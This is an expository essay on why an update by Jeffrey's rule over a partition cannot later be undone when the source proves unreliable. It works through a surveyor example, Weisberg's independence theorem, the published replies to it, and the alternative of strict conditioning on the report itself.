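# Discounting an unreliable source under Jeffrey's rule of probability updating

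## The problem, and the terms needed to state it

Jeffrey's rule is a formula for revising degrees of belief when experience makes some possibilities more likely without making any of them certain. The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed it in 1965 as a generalisation of the standard Bayesian rule, which treats all learning as becoming certain of something. The problem is that someone who uses Jeffrey's rule to revise their beliefs in response to a report, and then learns that the source was worthless, may find no way to undo the revision.

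For example, a surveyor tells a buyer that a house is sound, and the buyer becomes more confident that it is. A week later the buyer learns that this surveyor writes "sound" or "unsound" without regard to the state of the building. Let H stand for "the house is sound" and D for "this surveyor's verdicts are unconnected with the truth". Before the report, the buyer had no view either way about H and thought D unlikely, so p(H) = 0.5 and p(D) = 0.1.

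Most people would say that the buyer should go back to 0.5 after learning D. A rule for revising probabilities might fail to give that answer, and explaining why requires a few definitions.

### Credences and certain evidence

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Throughout, p is the buyer's credence function before the report and q is the one after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* opens with a tutorial that assigns a credence to each possibility in a list. These credences cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

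The buyer has four possibilities to think about, since H and D may each be true or false.

| Before the report | D true | D false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sound | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| House not sound | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

The conditional credence p(H | D) is the buyer's credence in H on the supposition that D is true. It equals p(H and D) divided by p(D), here 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. Two propositions are independent when supposing one does not change the credence in the other. H and D are independent because p(H) is also 0.5. This is a reasonable starting assumption, because a surveyor's bad habits do not affect the foundations of a house the surveyor has not yet visited.

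A partition is a set of possibilities, called cells, exactly one of which is true. H and not-H form a partition of two cells, and the four possibilities in the body of the table form a finer one.

Under strict conditioning, the standard Bayesian rule, a person who becomes certain of a proposition E sets each new credence to the old credence given E. Credences in possibilities that conflict with E drop to zero, and the rest rise by a common factor so that they sum to 1. Their ratios stay the same because E is true in all the remaining possibilities, so learning E gives no reason to favour one over another. If the buyer had become certain of D before the surveyor said anything, the two entries of 0.45 would have fallen to zero, the two entries of 0.05 would each have risen tenfold, and the credence in H would still have been 0.5.

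### Why Jeffrey wanted another rule

Strict conditioning requires the listener or observer to become certain of some proposition. Jeffrey argued in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that there is often no such proposition, because "the senses are not telegraph lines" carrying finished sentences from the world. His example, borrowed from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell, is a record of someone reading Shakespeare. A listener is sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud but cannot say which, and so has a credence of about 0.5 in each. Once the record starts, the listener's credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9.

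Definite features of the sound caused this, but the listener cannot put them into a sentence. The sentence would be immensely long, and the listener would not recognise it if someone else wrote it out. Jeffrey thought that people are ordinarily in this position when they recognise a friend's handwriting or a familiar food by its smell, and that it is no sign of irrationality.

Jeffrey argued that the listener would leave out too much by conditioning only on what has newly become certain, even if all of it were included. The listener may now be certain that a man's voice came out of the loudspeaker, but that fact alone does not favour Gielgud.

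Uncertain evidence of this kind should still affect other beliefs. The Stanford entry retells an older example of Jeffrey's about a gambler who is confident that a horse called Mudrunner excels on muddy courses. Seeing a very cloudy sky makes the gambler more confident, though not certain, that the course will be muddy, and therefore more confident that Mudrunner will win. A rule of updating should determine how much the gambler's confidence in a win increases.

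### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's solution was to start from the effect of the experience and leave its content undescribed. The person identifies a partition E₁, …, Eₙ whose cells the experience directly affects, and takes from the experience a new credence for each cell. The credence in any other proposition X then follows:

q(X) = p(X | E₁) q(E₁) + … + p(X | Eₙ) q(Eₙ)

The new credence in X is a weighted average of the old credences in X given each cell, where the weights are the new credences in the cells. If the new credence in one cell is 1, the terms for the other cells are zero and the formula reduces to strict conditioning on that cell.

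For example, someone about to look at a cloth in a dim room has credence 0.3 that it is green and 0.7 that it is blue. From knowing the shop's stock, they also have credence 0.8 that the cloth is linen if it is green, and 0.2 that it is linen if it is blue. Their credence that it is linen is therefore 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. A glimpse of the cloth then raises their credence in green to 0.7 and lowers their credence in blue to 0.3. By Jeffrey's rule, their credence in linen becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

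| Possibility | Before the glimpse | After the glimpse |
|---|---|---|
| Green and linen | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Green and not linen | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Blue and linen | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Blue and not linen | 0.56 | 0.24 |

The glimpse has moved credence from blue to green without changing the odds of linen within either colour. Among the green possibilities, linen is four times as likely as not, both before and after the glimpse. Among the blue ones, the ratio stays at one to four.

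An update is rigid if it leaves every credence conditional on a cell of the partition unchanged, so that q(X | Eᵢ) = p(X | Eᵢ) for each cell and each X. Jeffrey showed that the formula holds if and only if the update is rigid. Rigidity is sufficient because any credence function q satisfies q(X) = q(X | E₁) q(E₁) + … + q(X | Eₙ) q(Eₙ) by the probability axioms, and rigidity lets us replace the new conditional credences with the old ones.

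So the formula itself is hardly open to dispute, but the claim that the update was rigid needs defending in each case. That claim is often plausible. The sound of the voice on the record changes the listener's opinion about who is reading, but it has no bearing on whether Olivier, supposing he is the reader, loved Vivien Leigh. Jeffrey did not think that every update is rigid, and wrote that neither strict conditioning nor the new formula is always right.

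If there are finitely many possibilities, some partition always satisfies the condition, because each possibility can be its own cell. Jeffrey noted this but did not think it helped in practice. The rule saves no work for a person who has to set a new credence for every possibility separately.

Jeffrey's rule takes its inputs, the partition and the new credences of its cells, as given. Schwarz (2013), in *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, describes someone who looks at tea leaves and becomes confident that the stock market will soon collapse, though none of their earlier opinions supported either the collapse or the predictive power of tea leaves. The new belief is irrational, but if they put the raised credence into Jeffrey's formula and adjust everything else to match, they have followed the formula correctly. Schwarz concludes that the formula is only a consequence of the probability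 calculus, not a rule about how opinions should change under experience, and that it needs a separate account of which inputs an experience warrants. That account cannot just assign fixed numbers to each kind of experience, because the credence someone should have after a glimpse depends partly on their credence before it.

### Undercutting and rebutting

Epistemologists call information like D a defeater, something that cancels or weakens the justification for a belief. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the vocabulary arguably came from law, where H. L. A. Hart applied the word "defeasible" to contracts that fraud or incapacity can void. Philosophers use "defeater" in two senses. If a person sees a widget under a blue light and believes that the widget is blue, some philosophers count the light itself as the defeater, whether or not the person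 is aware of it, and hold that it prevents the belief from being knowledge. Others count only the person's own belief that the light is blue, which takes away the justification. The second sense is the one that matters for the buyer, because a buyer who never learns that the surveyor is incompetent has no reason to revise anything.

The more important distinction is in how a defeater works, and Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, gives the standard example. An object's looking red is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to believe that it is red. Suppose someone then learns that red lights are shining on the object and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. It would now be unreasonable to infer that the object is red. But the lights are no reason to think it is some other colour, since red things can be under red lights too. The information about the lights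 undermines only the connection between looking red and being red. Pollock calls such information an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes the support a reason gives to a conclusion without itself counting against the conclusion.

A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying the conclusion. Pollock gives an example, though he uses it for another purpose. Smith says that it is raining, but Jones, whom you think just as reliable, says that it is sunny. Jones's statement is evidence about the weather, and would have been even if Smith had said nothing. Pollock says that, with nothing else to go on, you should believe neither of them.

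For the buyer, a crack through a load-bearing wall would be a rebutting defeater, while D is an undercutting one. Real discoveries often rebut and undercut at once. If the buyer learned that the seller had bribed the surveyor, the verdict would no longer be evidence about the house, but the bribe would also suggest that the seller had something to hide, which counts against the house directly. The example uses only D, and makes it independent of H, so that the defeater undercuts without rebutting.

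### Undercutting in terms of credence

Pollock's theory deals with beliefs that are justified or not, and has to be translated before it can apply to credences. The difference between Smith's rival and the red lights suggests how. A rebutter has force even when it arrives alone, whereas an undercutter has nothing to work on until there is a reason for it to undercut. So one compares the buyer's conditional credences at two times. If D is a pure undercutter, then

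- before the report, p(H | D) = p(H), and
- after the report, q(H | D) < q(H).

The crack in the wall fails the first condition, because hearing about it would have lowered the buyer's opinion of the house with or without the survey.

The second condition requires only that D lower the credence in H by some amount. In the surveyor's case, q(H | D) ought to be exactly 0.5, however high the report has pushed q(H), because the buyer has no other evidence about the house. A buyer who had known D all along would have ignored the report and stayed at 0.5, and it is hard to see why learning the report first should make a difference. If the buyer had learned only that the surveyor was somewhat careless, the credence should have fallen by less.

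In 2009, the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg stated the same two conditions using the example of a jelly bean that looks red and the later discovery that the lighting was tricky. He proved that if the first condition holds, a Jeffrey update whose partition is just "red" and "not red" can never make the second hold. If his proof applies to the buyer, and the buyer took in the report by a Jeffrey update on H and not-H, then learning D will not change the buyer's confidence in H.

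### Old reports and new ones

Suppose the surveyor reports on Monday, the buyer learns D on Wednesday, and on Friday the surveyor visits again and sends a second favourable report. On Wednesday the buyer may be unable to give up the confidence that Monday's report produced. Separately, the buyer may give Friday's report more weight than it deserves.

The buyer can avoid one mistake and still make the other. A buyer could discard Friday's letter unread but keep all the confidence gained on Monday. A buyer could also, oddly, return to 0.5 on Wednesday and then let the same surveyor raise the figure again on Friday.

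The two faults also arise at different places in the formalism. Whether learning D removes the credence that an earlier report produced depends on q(H | D), a conditional credence the buyer already has after updating on Monday's report. Whether learning D reduces the effect of later reports depends on the inputs to a later update, including how far Friday's report should shift the odds on H (its Bayes factor), and Jeffrey's formula does not determine those inputs. Schwarz's remarks on the dimly lit cloth concern the second fault. After a glimpse, someone who takes the light to be white should become more confident that the cloth is green, but someone who already thought the light was not white should not, and should perhaps become less confident. Even a theory of inputs that got this exactly right would not help a person who learns about the light only after the glimpse.

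The buyer may need both answers. They need to know how much weight Monday's report still deserves before deciding whether to sign the contract on Thursday, and how far to trust the surveyor's future reports before deciding whether to hire the same surveyor for the next house.

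## Test whether the update can be undone

Suppose Monday's report raised the buyer's credence in H from 0.5 to 0.9, and the buyer updated on it by Jeffrey's rule with H and not-H as the only cells. Learning D on Wednesday then leaves the credence at 0.9. This follows from a theorem with a short proof. Weisberg calls the theorem "Rigidity Preserves Independence" in *Commutativity or Holism?*.

### The proof

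The theorem is that if p(H | D) = p(H), and the change from p to q is rigid on H and not-H, then q(H | D) = q(H). H, not-H and D must all have credences above zero so that the conditional credences exist. Weisberg's proof is three lines long, and Konek gives a longer one in *The Art of Learning*. Here is the argument with every step written out.

1. p(H | D) = p(H). This is the assumption that D was irrelevant to H before the report.
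2. p(D | H) = p(D). Independence is symmetric, because p(H and D) equals both p(H | D) p(D) and p(D | H) p(H). Put p(H) in place of p(H | D), set the two products equal, and divide by p(H).
3. p(D | not-H) = p(D). The credence in D is a weighted average of p(D | H) and p(D | not-H). Since p(D | H) already equals the average, p(D | not-H) must equal it too.
4. q(D | H) = p(D) and q(D | not-H) = p(D). This is the step that uses rigidity, which carries the conditional credences in lines 2 and 3 through the update unchanged.
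5. q(D) = q(D | H) q(H) + q(D | not-H) q(not-H) = p(D) × [q(H) + q(not-H)] = p(D).
6. q(D | H) = q(D), from lines 4 and 5.
7. q(H | D) = q(H), by the symmetry of independence again, now applied to q.

The result is easy to miss because rigidity concerns credences conditional on H, while the buyer on Wednesday needs a credence in H conditional on D. Symmetry connects the two. Line 5 also implies that the report leaves the buyer's opinion of the surveyor unchanged. Huber (2014) builds a defence of Jeffrey's rule on that consequence in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*.

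The buyer's table after Monday's report shows the theorem at work.

| After the report | D true | D false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sound | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| House not sound | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

Jeffrey's rule has multiplied both entries in the top row by 1.8 and both entries in the row below by 0.2. On Wednesday the buyer becomes certain of D, drops the "D false" column and rescales what remains. The credence in H is now 0.09/0.1 = 0.9.

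The odds on H in the "D true" column went from 1:1 to 9:1, just as they did in the other column. So the buyer has given the report a Bayes factor of 9 even if the surveyor's verdict has nothing to do with the house. Learning D after the report therefore doesn't change the buyer's credence in H, and this would still be true if the buyer had begun with a credence of 0.4 in D, or if the report had raised the credence in H to 0.99.

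### More than two cells

Surveyors often grade a house instead of passing or failing it, so the buyer might update over three cells, such as "sound", "minor defects" and "major defects". Miller (2016), in *Updating, undermining, and perceptual learning*, states that if D is independent of every cell before a rigid update, it is independent of every cell afterwards. This version of the theorem covers any number of cells, and Miller credits it to a later paper by Weisberg.

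The proof is similar. Independence is symmetric, so p(D | Eᵢ) = p(D) for each cell Eᵢ, and rigidity then gives q(D | Eᵢ) = p(D). The new credences in the cells sum to 1, so averaging over the cells gives q(D) = p(D). Therefore q(D | Eᵢ) = q(D) for each cell, and by symmetry q(Eᵢ | D) = q(Eᵢ).

D can be independent of one cell without being independent of every cell. Suppose the buyer's credences in the three grades are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the buyer knows that the agency never sends its careless surveyors to houses it suspects of major defects. Suppose also that the buyer's credence in D is 0.1 given that the house is sound, 0.2 given minor defects, and 0 given major ones. D is then independent of "sound", since p(D) is also 0.1, but not of the other two cells.

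Now a report moves the three credences to 0.6, 0.35 and 0.05. The credence in D rises to 0.13, and the credence in "sound" given D is 0.06/0.13, or about 0.46. Learning D therefore lowers the buyer's confidence that the house is sound, but by too much, since a buyer who had known D all along and ignored the report would have a credence of 0.5. The buyer's credence falls below 0.5 because the report raised "minor defects" by a larger factor than "sound", and the buyer still gives the report full weight after learning that it was worthless.

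### The jellybean and the case for holism

In Weisberg's jellybean case, seeing the bean raises your credence that it is red from 1/10 to 9/10. You then notice that the room's light fixtures have a red tint, so your credence should fall back to 1/10. But if you updated by Jeffrey's rule on "red" and "not red", it stays at 9/10.

For the tint to undermine the update, the experience itself would have to create a negative correlation between "the lighting is tinted" and "the jellybean is red", which a rigid update cannot do. Weisberg concludes that discovering the tint can lower your credence in red only if the tint was evidence against red from the beginning.

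In Konek's example, you have spent an hour reading the news while leaning on your left elbow, which has no bearing on whether you are about to have a heart attack. Then your left arm starts to tingle and you panic. A stranger points out that you have been leaning on your elbow, and you remember that this can pinch a nerve and make the arm tingle. You ought to calm down. But if you had responded to the tingling with a Jeffrey update on "heart attack" and "no heart attack", the stranger's remark would not reduce your fear.

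Both philosophers draw on holism, the view that what an experience supports always depends on background beliefs. Weisberg traces it to W. V. O. Quine's claim that no theory can be tested against experience in isolation. On Weisberg's strong version, for any experience and any empirical proposition, your confidence in that proposition after the experience should depend on your confidence in some other proposition. This applies even to a more cautious belief, such as that the jellybean appears red. If a neurology laboratory called to tell you that you are a poor judge of your own colour experiences, you should become less confident in that belief too.

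The theorem is hard for a holist to accept because it applies so widely. As Konek points out, any proposition describing conditions that make your belief-forming process unreliable should become a defeater once the process has run, and most such propositions were irrelevant to the subject beforehand. Almost every learning experience should therefore create the kind of dependence that a rigid update prevents. Weisberg concludes that Jeffrey let the foundations of Bayesian updating be uncertain but did not remove them, since his rule still requires propositions whose credences experience alone can settle. Weisberg also uses the theorem to explain a clash between holism and commutativity, the requirement that the order of the evidence not matter.

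Weisberg grants that some readers will instead reject holism, the claim that every belief is open to undercutting. Some philosophers, for instance, think that the justification for a perceptual belief depends on how reliable your eyes really are, whatever you think of them. The surveyor's case needs only the much weaker premise that a belief based on a surveyor's letter is open to undercutting, which hardly anyone would deny.

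### A test to run before updating

The buyer can use the theorem to check, before the surveyor visits, whether a planned update will allow a later discount. The buyer lists the cells whose credences the experience will change directly, then asks whether learning of a suspected fault in the source before the report would change the credence in any of those cells. If it would not, the buyer can expect no discount on learning of the fault afterwards. The check can be done in advance because it uses only the old credences.

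If the fault does bear on the cells, a short calculation gives the size of the change. Let F be any fault. Under a rigid update on H and not-H,

q(H and F) = p(F | H) q(H) = p(H and F) × q(H)/p(H),

and the same holds with not-H in place of H. Dividing one equation by the other shows that the odds on H given F, after the report, equal the odds on H given F before the report multiplied by the report's Bayes factor. In the buyer's case that factor is 9, whatever F is.

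The table applies this to four things the buyer might learn after the report. The starting figures for the bribe and the neighbouring houses are illustrative assumptions.

| What the buyer learns | Credence in H given this, before the report | Credence in H after the report and this news, by Jeffrey's rule | Credence the buyer ought to have |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surveyor's verdicts are unconnected with the truth (D) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
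| The seller bribed the surveyor to write "sound" | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.3 |
| The houses on both sides have subsided | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The surveyor has never been wrong | 0.5 | 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

The rule handles the subsidence correctly. Subsidence next door is evidence about the house and casts no doubt on the surveyor, so the buyer should weigh it against the undiscounted report. Multiplying the odds of 1:9 by the factor of 9 gives even odds, or a credence of 0.5.

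The bribe is the case most likely to mislead. Learning of it lowers the buyer's credence from 0.9 to 0.79, but only because of what a bribe suggests about the house. The report still counts in full, when it should count for nothing and leave the credence at 0.3. A change in credence after bad news about a source therefore doesn't prove that the update allowed for the source's unreliability.

A source's faults are usually independent of the subject it reports on. A thermometer, for instance, is no more likely to be broken on a warm day than on a cold one. So in the purest cases of unreliability, someone who has updated on the subject matter alone should expect no discount.

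### Good news about the source

The last row of the table shows that the theorem rules out a rise in credence as well as a fall, because its conclusion is an equation. Miller, crediting the point to an anonymous referee, gives the example of a child's new bike that looks green. If you then learn that you have taken a drug that makes your colour vision unusually reliable, you should become more confident that the bike is green. A rigid update on the bike's colour does not allow this if the drug and the colour were independent to begin with.

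Good and bad news are tied together by arithmetic. The credence in H is an average of the credence in H given D and the credence in H given not-D, weighted by the credences in D and not-D. Suppose the buyer is at 0.9 after the report, still has credence 0.1 in D, and would rightly return to 0.5 on learning D. Then

0.9 = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × q(H | not-D),

which makes q(H | not-D) about 0.94. A buyer who confirms that the surveyor's verdicts do track the truth should therefore gain a little confidence. Under Jeffrey's rule on H and not-H, both conditional credences are 0.9, so checking the surveyor's credentials cannot help the buyer judge Monday's report, whatever the check finds.

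### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies only to the cells of the partition. D can be independent of some other proposition before the update and depend on it afterwards. For example, let V be the proposition that the same surveyor, sent back to the house, would again write "sound". Suppose the buyer thinks that if D is true, the surveyor writes "sound" half the time whatever the house is like, and that if D is false, the surveyor is right nine times in ten. Before the report, the buyer's credence in V is 0.5 whether or not D is true, so D and V are independent.

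After the report, with the credence in H at 0.9, the credence in V is still 0.5 given D, but given not-D it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The update was rigid, yet it has made V and D dependent. When the buyer learns D, their credence that a second visit would produce another "sound" falls from about 0.79 to 0.5, while their credence that the house is sound stays at 0.9. The buyer now expects a second verdict to be no better than a coin toss, but keeps all the confidence gained from the first.

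Miller uses the same gap to argue that Weisberg's conclusion is too pessimistic. One experience can change many credences at once. A glimpse of a ball may make you more confident that it is red and that it is spherical, and you then have to update over combinations of colour and shape. Rigidity holds for the combinations, but credences conditional on the colour alone can change. If the combinations include the suspected fault, the colour and the fault can become dependent, which is the idea behind finer partitions.

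The theorem also doesn't cover updates that are not rigid on H and not-H. Mandelkern and Rothschild (2018), in *Independence Day?*, a paper on presupposition in language, show that learning conditional information does not in general preserve independence. Suppose the buyer becomes certain only that either D is true or the house is sound. This rules out the possibility that the house is unsound and D is false, which had credence 0.45, and the three remaining possibilities scale up in proportion. The credence in H rises to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, close to the figure the Jeffrey update gave. But the credence in H given D is still 0.5, so learning D would completely undo the rise. The drawback is that the update also raises the credence in D, from 0.1 to about 0.18.

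### Rigidity as a condition for using the rule

Jeffrey's defenders accept the proof but dispute what it counts against. Jeffrey treated rigidity as something to check before using the formula, so on his view the formula does not apply when rigidity fails. Miller reads Weisberg as assuming instead that the rule must either cover every case of learning from perception or be abandoned.

The surveyor's case shows why rigidity on H and not-H is implausible. Before the report, supposing that the house is unsound has no bearing on the surveyor, so the buyer's credence in D on that supposition is 0.1. After a favourable report, the same supposition implies that the surveyor got the house wrong, which should make the buyer suspicious. Suppose the buyer now has credence 0.9 in H and 0.1 in D, and would return to 0.5 in H on learning D. Then the credence in "unsound and D" is 0.05 and the credence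 in "unsound" is 0.1, so q(D | not-H) is 0.5, five times its old value. Rigidity requires this value to stay at 0.1, so a buyer who would discount the report in this way violates rigidity on this partition.

Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, objects to Weisberg's argument on these grounds. Wagner says that Weisberg applied Jeffrey's rule to a partition for which the rigidity condition clearly fails, and that the rule allows for later defeaters when the partition is appropriate. The main arguments for Jeffrey's rule also depend on rigidity. Leitgeb and Pettigrew (2010), in *An Objective Justification of Bayesianism II*, start from the norm that people should make their credences as accurate as they can, and find that Jeffrey's rule violates it unless one assumes rigidity. Another argument shows that a bookmaker could inflict a sure loss on someone who departs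 from the rule. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, points out that this argument also applies only where rigidity holds, and adds that even then the rule is not always safe to use.

This reading protects the rule from refutation but may leave it with little use. Konek argues that if almost every experience creates new undercutting defeaters, then by Jeffrey's own standard it is almost never right to use his rule. Weisberg had anticipated the appeal to a different partition, and replied that if the cells are fine enough, choosing them and their new values already settles the update, so the rule adds nothing.

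*Jeffrey conditioning, rigidity, and the defeasible red jelly bean* (2014) offers a more modest use for the rule. Weisberg's argument needs rigidity to hold for every proposition at once, but calculating the new credence in a single proposition X requires only q(X | H) = p(X | H) and the matching equation for not-H. Konek's example of a pathologist looking at stained cells shows how these equations can hold for one proposition and fail for another. After looking, she is 80% confident that the sample is a certain carcinoma. Her credence that the patient will survive, supposing it is that carcinoma, stays the same, so she can use Jeffrey's formula to revise her credence in survival. She should not use it for the proposition that someone mislabelled the slide.

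The buyer can likewise use the formula to work out how Monday's report affects the credence that the house will need no repairs next year, provided the report bears on repairs only through the soundness of the house. It is a bad way to work out how the report affects D. The buyer can therefore keep using the rule for most purposes, but has to get the missing number, q(H | D), from somewhere else.

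On both readings, then, the buyer should not take in the report by a wholesale update on H and not-H if its reliability might later come into question. The readings differ over whether the fault lies with Jeffrey's rule or only with the person who applied it in this case. Miller reports that Weisberg's view in conversation is milder than the published argument suggests. Weisberg takes the puzzle as a reason to prefer an objective kind of Bayesianism that lets people update directly on their perceptual states.

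### The same result in two other systems

Weisberg later argued in *Updating, Undermining, and Independence* (2015) that the problem does not come from using probabilities to represent belief. Huber reports that the paper extends the problem to ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, two other formal accounts of belief.

Wolfgang Spohn's ranking theory grades disbelief with whole numbers. Rank 0 means no disbelief, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank among the possibilities in which it is true, and you believe a proposition when its negation has a rank above 0. *Ranking functions and rankings on languages* (Huber, 2006) compares ranks to orders of magnitude of probability, with higher ranks corresponding to lower probabilities. Learning uses addition and subtraction where probability theory uses multiplication and division.

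Suppose the buyer starts with no view about H and mildly disbelieves D. The two possibilities where D is true each have rank 1, and the two where it is false each have rank 0. The report then adds 2 to the rank of each possibility in which the house is unsound. Where D is true, "sound" now has rank 1 and "unsound" has rank 3. When the buyer becomes certain of D, these ranks drop to 0 and 2. The buyer then disbelieves "unsound" to degree 2, as firmly as before learning D.

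Dempster–Shafer theory lets a person withhold support from both a proposition and its negation. The person divides a total mass of 1 among propositions. *Reasoning with Belief Functions* defines the belief in a proposition as the sum of the masses on propositions that imply it, and its plausibility as 1 minus the belief in its negation. After a report, the person might put mass 0.8 on H and leave 0.2 on the trivial proposition that H is either true or false. The belief in H is then 0.8, and the plausibility of H is 1 because no mass supports not-H.

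Dempster's rule combines separate pieces of evidence in this theory. It multiplies their masses and gives each product to the conjunction of their propositions, rescaling if some of the conjunctions are contradictory. Learning D for certain puts a mass of 1 on D. Combining this with the report puts 0.8 on "H and D" and 0.2 on D alone, so the belief in H is still 0.8. Here too, the buyer recorded the report as support for H whether or not D was true, so becoming certain of D later cannot remove that support. Huber thinks his defence of Jeffrey's rule works equally well for both of these theories.

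## Decide whether to record the report or only its effect

In ranking theory and Dempster–Shafer theory, as under Jeffrey's rule, the buyer recorded only how the surveyor's letter changed their opinion of the house. The simplest solution is to record the letter itself. Let R be the proposition that the surveyor said the house is sound. When the buyer reads the letter, they become certain of R and update by strict conditioning.

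### Condition on what the surveyor said

To do this, the buyer needs to judge, before the letter arrives, how likely each kind of surveyor is to write "sound". Suppose a reliable surveyor writes it with probability 0.85 if the house is sound and 0.05 if it is not, while an unreliable one writes it with probability 0.45 either way. The buyer multiplies each original credence by the matching probability to get the credence in that possibility together with R, then divides each result by their total, 0.45, to get the new credences.

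| Possibility | Before | Probability of "sound" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House sound, D true | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.05 |
| House not sound, D true | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.05 |
| House sound, D false | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.3825 | 0.85 |
| House not sound, D false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.45 | 1 |

So q(H) = 0.9 and q(D) = 0.1, as after the Jeffrey update. But q(H | D) is now 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so learning D on Wednesday takes the buyer all the way back to 0.5. A friend who asked on Tuesday how confident the buyer was in the house and in the surveyor could not tell which method the buyer had used. The methods differ only in how they divide the 0.1 for D between a sound house and an unsound one. Jeffrey's rule on H and not-H gives 0.09 to a sound house and 0.01 to an unsound one, while conditioning on R gives 0.05 to each.

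The theorem about rigid updates no longer rules out changes in credences conditional on H, because the cells are now R and not-R. The credence in D given that the house is unsound rises from 0.1 to 0.5, an increase in suspicion that a two-cell update on the house had ruled out.

Conditioning on R also handles inconclusive news about the surveyor. Suppose the buyer hears a rumour that raises their credence in D from 0.1 to 0.6. Their credence in H is 0.5 given D and about 0.94 given not-D, so their overall credence in H becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.94, or about 0.68. This step applies Jeffrey's rule with D and not-D as the cells, and it is sound as long as the rumour bears on the house only through the surveyor's reliability.

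The credence in D stayed at 0.1 only because reliable and unreliable surveyors were equally likely to write "sound". The buyer thought the house equally likely to be sound or not, so the probability for a reliable surveyor was (0.85 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45, the same as for an unreliable one. Now suppose an unreliable surveyor writes "sound" about every house. The two products for D become 0.05 each and the total becomes 0.505. The credence in D rises to 0.1/0.505, or about 0.20, because a favourable letter is now some evidence that the surveyor sends favourable letters to everyone. The credence in H reaches only 0.4325/0.505, or about 0.86. If an unreliable surveyor instead feared lawsuits and condemned nearly every house, a favourable letter would lower the credence in D.

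| How often an unreliable surveyor writes "sound" | q(D) | q(H) | q(H given D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 45% of the time | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Always | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

The discount works in every row. A Jeffrey update on H and not-H would have left D at 0.1 in all of them, so the buyer would also have failed to learn about the writer from the letter.

### Everyday undermining

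Pryor's *Problems for Credulism* (2013) discusses a case with the same structure. Ernie says that a pet called Precious is a bird, which supports the belief that Precious can fly. Orna rebuts this by saying that Precious is a dog. Ursula undercuts Ernie's report by saying that he has no idea what species Precious is and was guessing. Pryor calls Orna's statement opposing evidence and Ursula's undermining evidence.

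Ursula doesn't dispute that Ernie spoke. She undermines the inference from what Ernie said to what is true of Precious, as D undermines the inference from R to H. Pryor calls this kind of undermining "quotidian" (everyday), and Miller describes how it would apply to the child's bike. You update on "it appears that the bike is green", which raises your credence that the bike is green only to the extent that you doubt you have taken a drug that distorts colours. If you later come to believe you have taken the drug, the appearance no longer supports the claim that the bike is green.

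Quotidian undermining requires some prior trust in the source. Before the letter came, the buyer had a credence of 0.0225 + 0.0225 = 0.045 in a false assurance, where the surveyor writes "sound" about a house that is not. The letter raises this to 0.1, because one of the two things a false assurance requires, a report of "sound", has now happened. A sound house rules out a false assurance, so the buyer's new credence in H cannot exceed their new credence that there was no false assurance, which cannot exceed their old credence of 0.955 that there would be none. Whatever the figures, conditioning on R alone cannot make the buyer more confident in the house than they already were that the surveyor would not give a false assurance.

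In *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, Miller examines this argument as an objection to dogmatism, a theory of perception. Dogmatists hold that seeing your hands justifies you in believing that you have hands, even if you have no prior justification for thinking that you aren't a handless brain in a vat that seems to see hands. If you respond to the experience by conditioning only on "I have an experience as if I have hands", you can end up confident that you have hands only if you were already confident that the vat story was false. Miller answers that the dogmatist can update directly on "I have hands".

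The corresponding move for the buyer is to update on H, and the theorem then applies again. There is less reason to make that move for a surveyor's letter than for the sight of one's own hands. Most people would accept that a stranger's letter should not persuade someone who has no prior opinion about whether such letters are true.

### When the buyer doubts what the letter said

A holist will point out that the belief in R can be undercut too. The buyer may have misread the letter, read it while drugged, or confused it in memory with a letter about another house. Let M be the proposition that the buyer was too tired to read properly, so that what they took the letter to say had no connection with what it said. If the buyer has conditioned on R, learning M changes nothing, because, as Miller notes, a proposition with credence 1 is independent of every other proposition with a credence above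 zero. The buyer stays certain of R and keeps the credence of 0.9 in H, so the failure that D exposed in the Jeffrey update now affects the belief about the letter instead of the belief about the house.

The buyer could instead condition on A, the proposition that the letter seemed to say "sound". Suppose the buyer's credence in M is 0.05 and M is independent of all facts about the house and the surveyor. Suppose also that a tired buyer seems to read "sound" with probability 0.45 whatever the letter says, while an alert buyer reads it correctly. Conditioning on A then gives a credence of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.88 in H and about 0.97 in R. Learning D returns the credence in H to 0.5, as does learning M.

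But the buyer is now certain of A. Weisberg's imagined call from the neurology laboratory would count against A, and so would evidence that the buyer's memory of Monday is poor. The buyer could retreat again to "it seems to me that the letter seemed to say 'sound'", but that proposition would then become certain. Wherever the buyer stops, strict conditioning leaves one proposition that no later evidence can make less certain. Miller concludes that updating on appearances solves Weisberg's puzzle only for someone who accepts that beliefs about appearances cannot be undermined and that all undermining is quotidian. Gallow, in *How to Learn from Theory-Dependent Evidence; or Commutativity and Holism*, takes the failure as a reason to look for a new rule.

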